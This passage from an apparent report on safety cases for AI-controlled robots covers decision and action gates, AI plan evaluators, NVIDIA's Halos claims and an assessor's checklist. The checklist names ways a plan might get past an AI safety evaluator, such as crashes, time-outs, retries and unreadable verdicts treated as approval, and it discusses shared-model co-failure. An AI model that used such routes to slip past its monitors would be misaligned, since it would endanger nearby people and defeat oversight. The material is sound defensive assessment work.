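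The two gates also need to work together. In one of their examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. If the decision gate rejected the plan, the robot would freeze while holding the pan. They suggest that the decision gate let the robot continue if the action gate can keep it far enough from the child. Because the pan is hot, that distance might be 1 metre, for example, instead of the 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk.

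*Modular Safety Guardrails* argues convincingly for using several kinds of check, but it is a position paper, and its examples are not experiments. It shows the gaps in each single method more clearly than it shows that modular guardrails close them. Kim and colleagues accept that guardrails built on AI models may share training data and design choices with the planner, and so fail when it does. They call for ways to measure this dependence, and the co-failure test described earlier does this for evaluators.

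Others argue that AI can perform a safety function if developers support it with enough evidence. TR 5469 and the Machinery Regulation both allow this. It matters most where simple sensors are not enough. A light curtain can guard a fixed cell, but a humanoid walking through a warehouse needs a way to recognise people around it.

The type of judgement probably matters more than whether AI makes it. "Is there a person within two metres?" has a definite answer, so developers can test a detector on huge numbers of recorded scenes and measure how often it misses someone. Success at this wouldn't justify trusting AI to answer "Is this plan safe?", which covers an open-ended set of hazards and on which even experts sometimes disagree. For the battery cell, it makes sense to use conventional functions wherever a sensor can measure the hazard, and proven rules to catch known faults in plans. An AI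 evaluator can look for other problems, but the safety case shouldn't rely on it beyond its measured performance.

### NVIDIA's Halos and the Digit humanoid

The best-known industrial attempt to build AI into safety functions is Halos for Robotics, which NVIDIA launched in June 2026 under the slogan "AI-driven safety is the key". Halos combines the IGX Thor robot computer with safety software. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building both into its own system for detecting people.

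NVIDIA says that part of IGX Thor, a "safety island" with its own power and clock, is SIL 3 capable. It also says that two outside assessors, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have confirmed that its work complies with safety standards for cars and robots. The company reports more than 22,000 hardware safety mechanisms and 7 million lines of assessed code.

None of these figures measures how often an AI model fails to detect a person. "SIL 3 capable" means engineers can use the hardware in a SIL 3 safety function, not that every function running on it reaches SIL 3. NVIDIA also says different processors in the computer can be paired for redundancy. Pairing them can catch a hardware fault in one, but if both run the same neural network, both will miss the same person.

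Another part of Halos adds cameras mounted around the building. These can see places that the robot's own cameras can't, which adds useful diversity, although poor lighting might affect both. FORT Robotics (2026), a partner building on this part, calls the result "safety-certifiable", which doesn't mean it has been certified.

NVIDIA sells the platform, its inspection lab checks products from companies in the Halos programme, and it says it leads the groups responsible for IEC 61508 and TS 22440. These roles overlap, so an assessor should ask who tested what, even though companies often lead standards work and FORT says the lab has outside accreditation. In any case, detecting people wouldn't help with the service plug, because a robot that stops for every passer-by could still unscrew a live busbar.

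### A checklist for the assessor

| Ask for | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| A top claim that names the robot, task, place and tolerated rate of harm | The claim is just that the robot is "safe" |
| A list of hazards from people who handle the equipment, with a safeguard for each | Only the software team or an AI model contributed to it |
| Test plans whose correct verdicts come from an outside source | The evaluator's own rules determined which plans were faulty |
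| Separate counts of misses and false rejections on this planner's own plans | The developers give one accuracy figure |
| Counts of joint failures, and a list of the models, data and sensors that components share | The developers multiplied failure rates from separate tests |
| Tests with wrong labels and missing objects | People corrected the scene description before every test |
| Attempts to get a plan past the evaluator, including through crashes, time-outs and retries | The system treats an unreadable verdict as approval |
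| A safe state for every step, including what the gripper does without power | The only answer is "press the emergency stop" |
| Certificates that name the safety function, its level and its conditions | The certificate covers a chip, but the claim concerns the AI model running on it |
| The version of every model, prompt and rule, and a list of changes that require new tests | A supplier can update the model without notice |
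| Logs of every verdict and near miss, and a threshold for taking the robot out of use | The company records only accidents |
| The strongest objections to the case, with the developers' answers | The developers say there are none |
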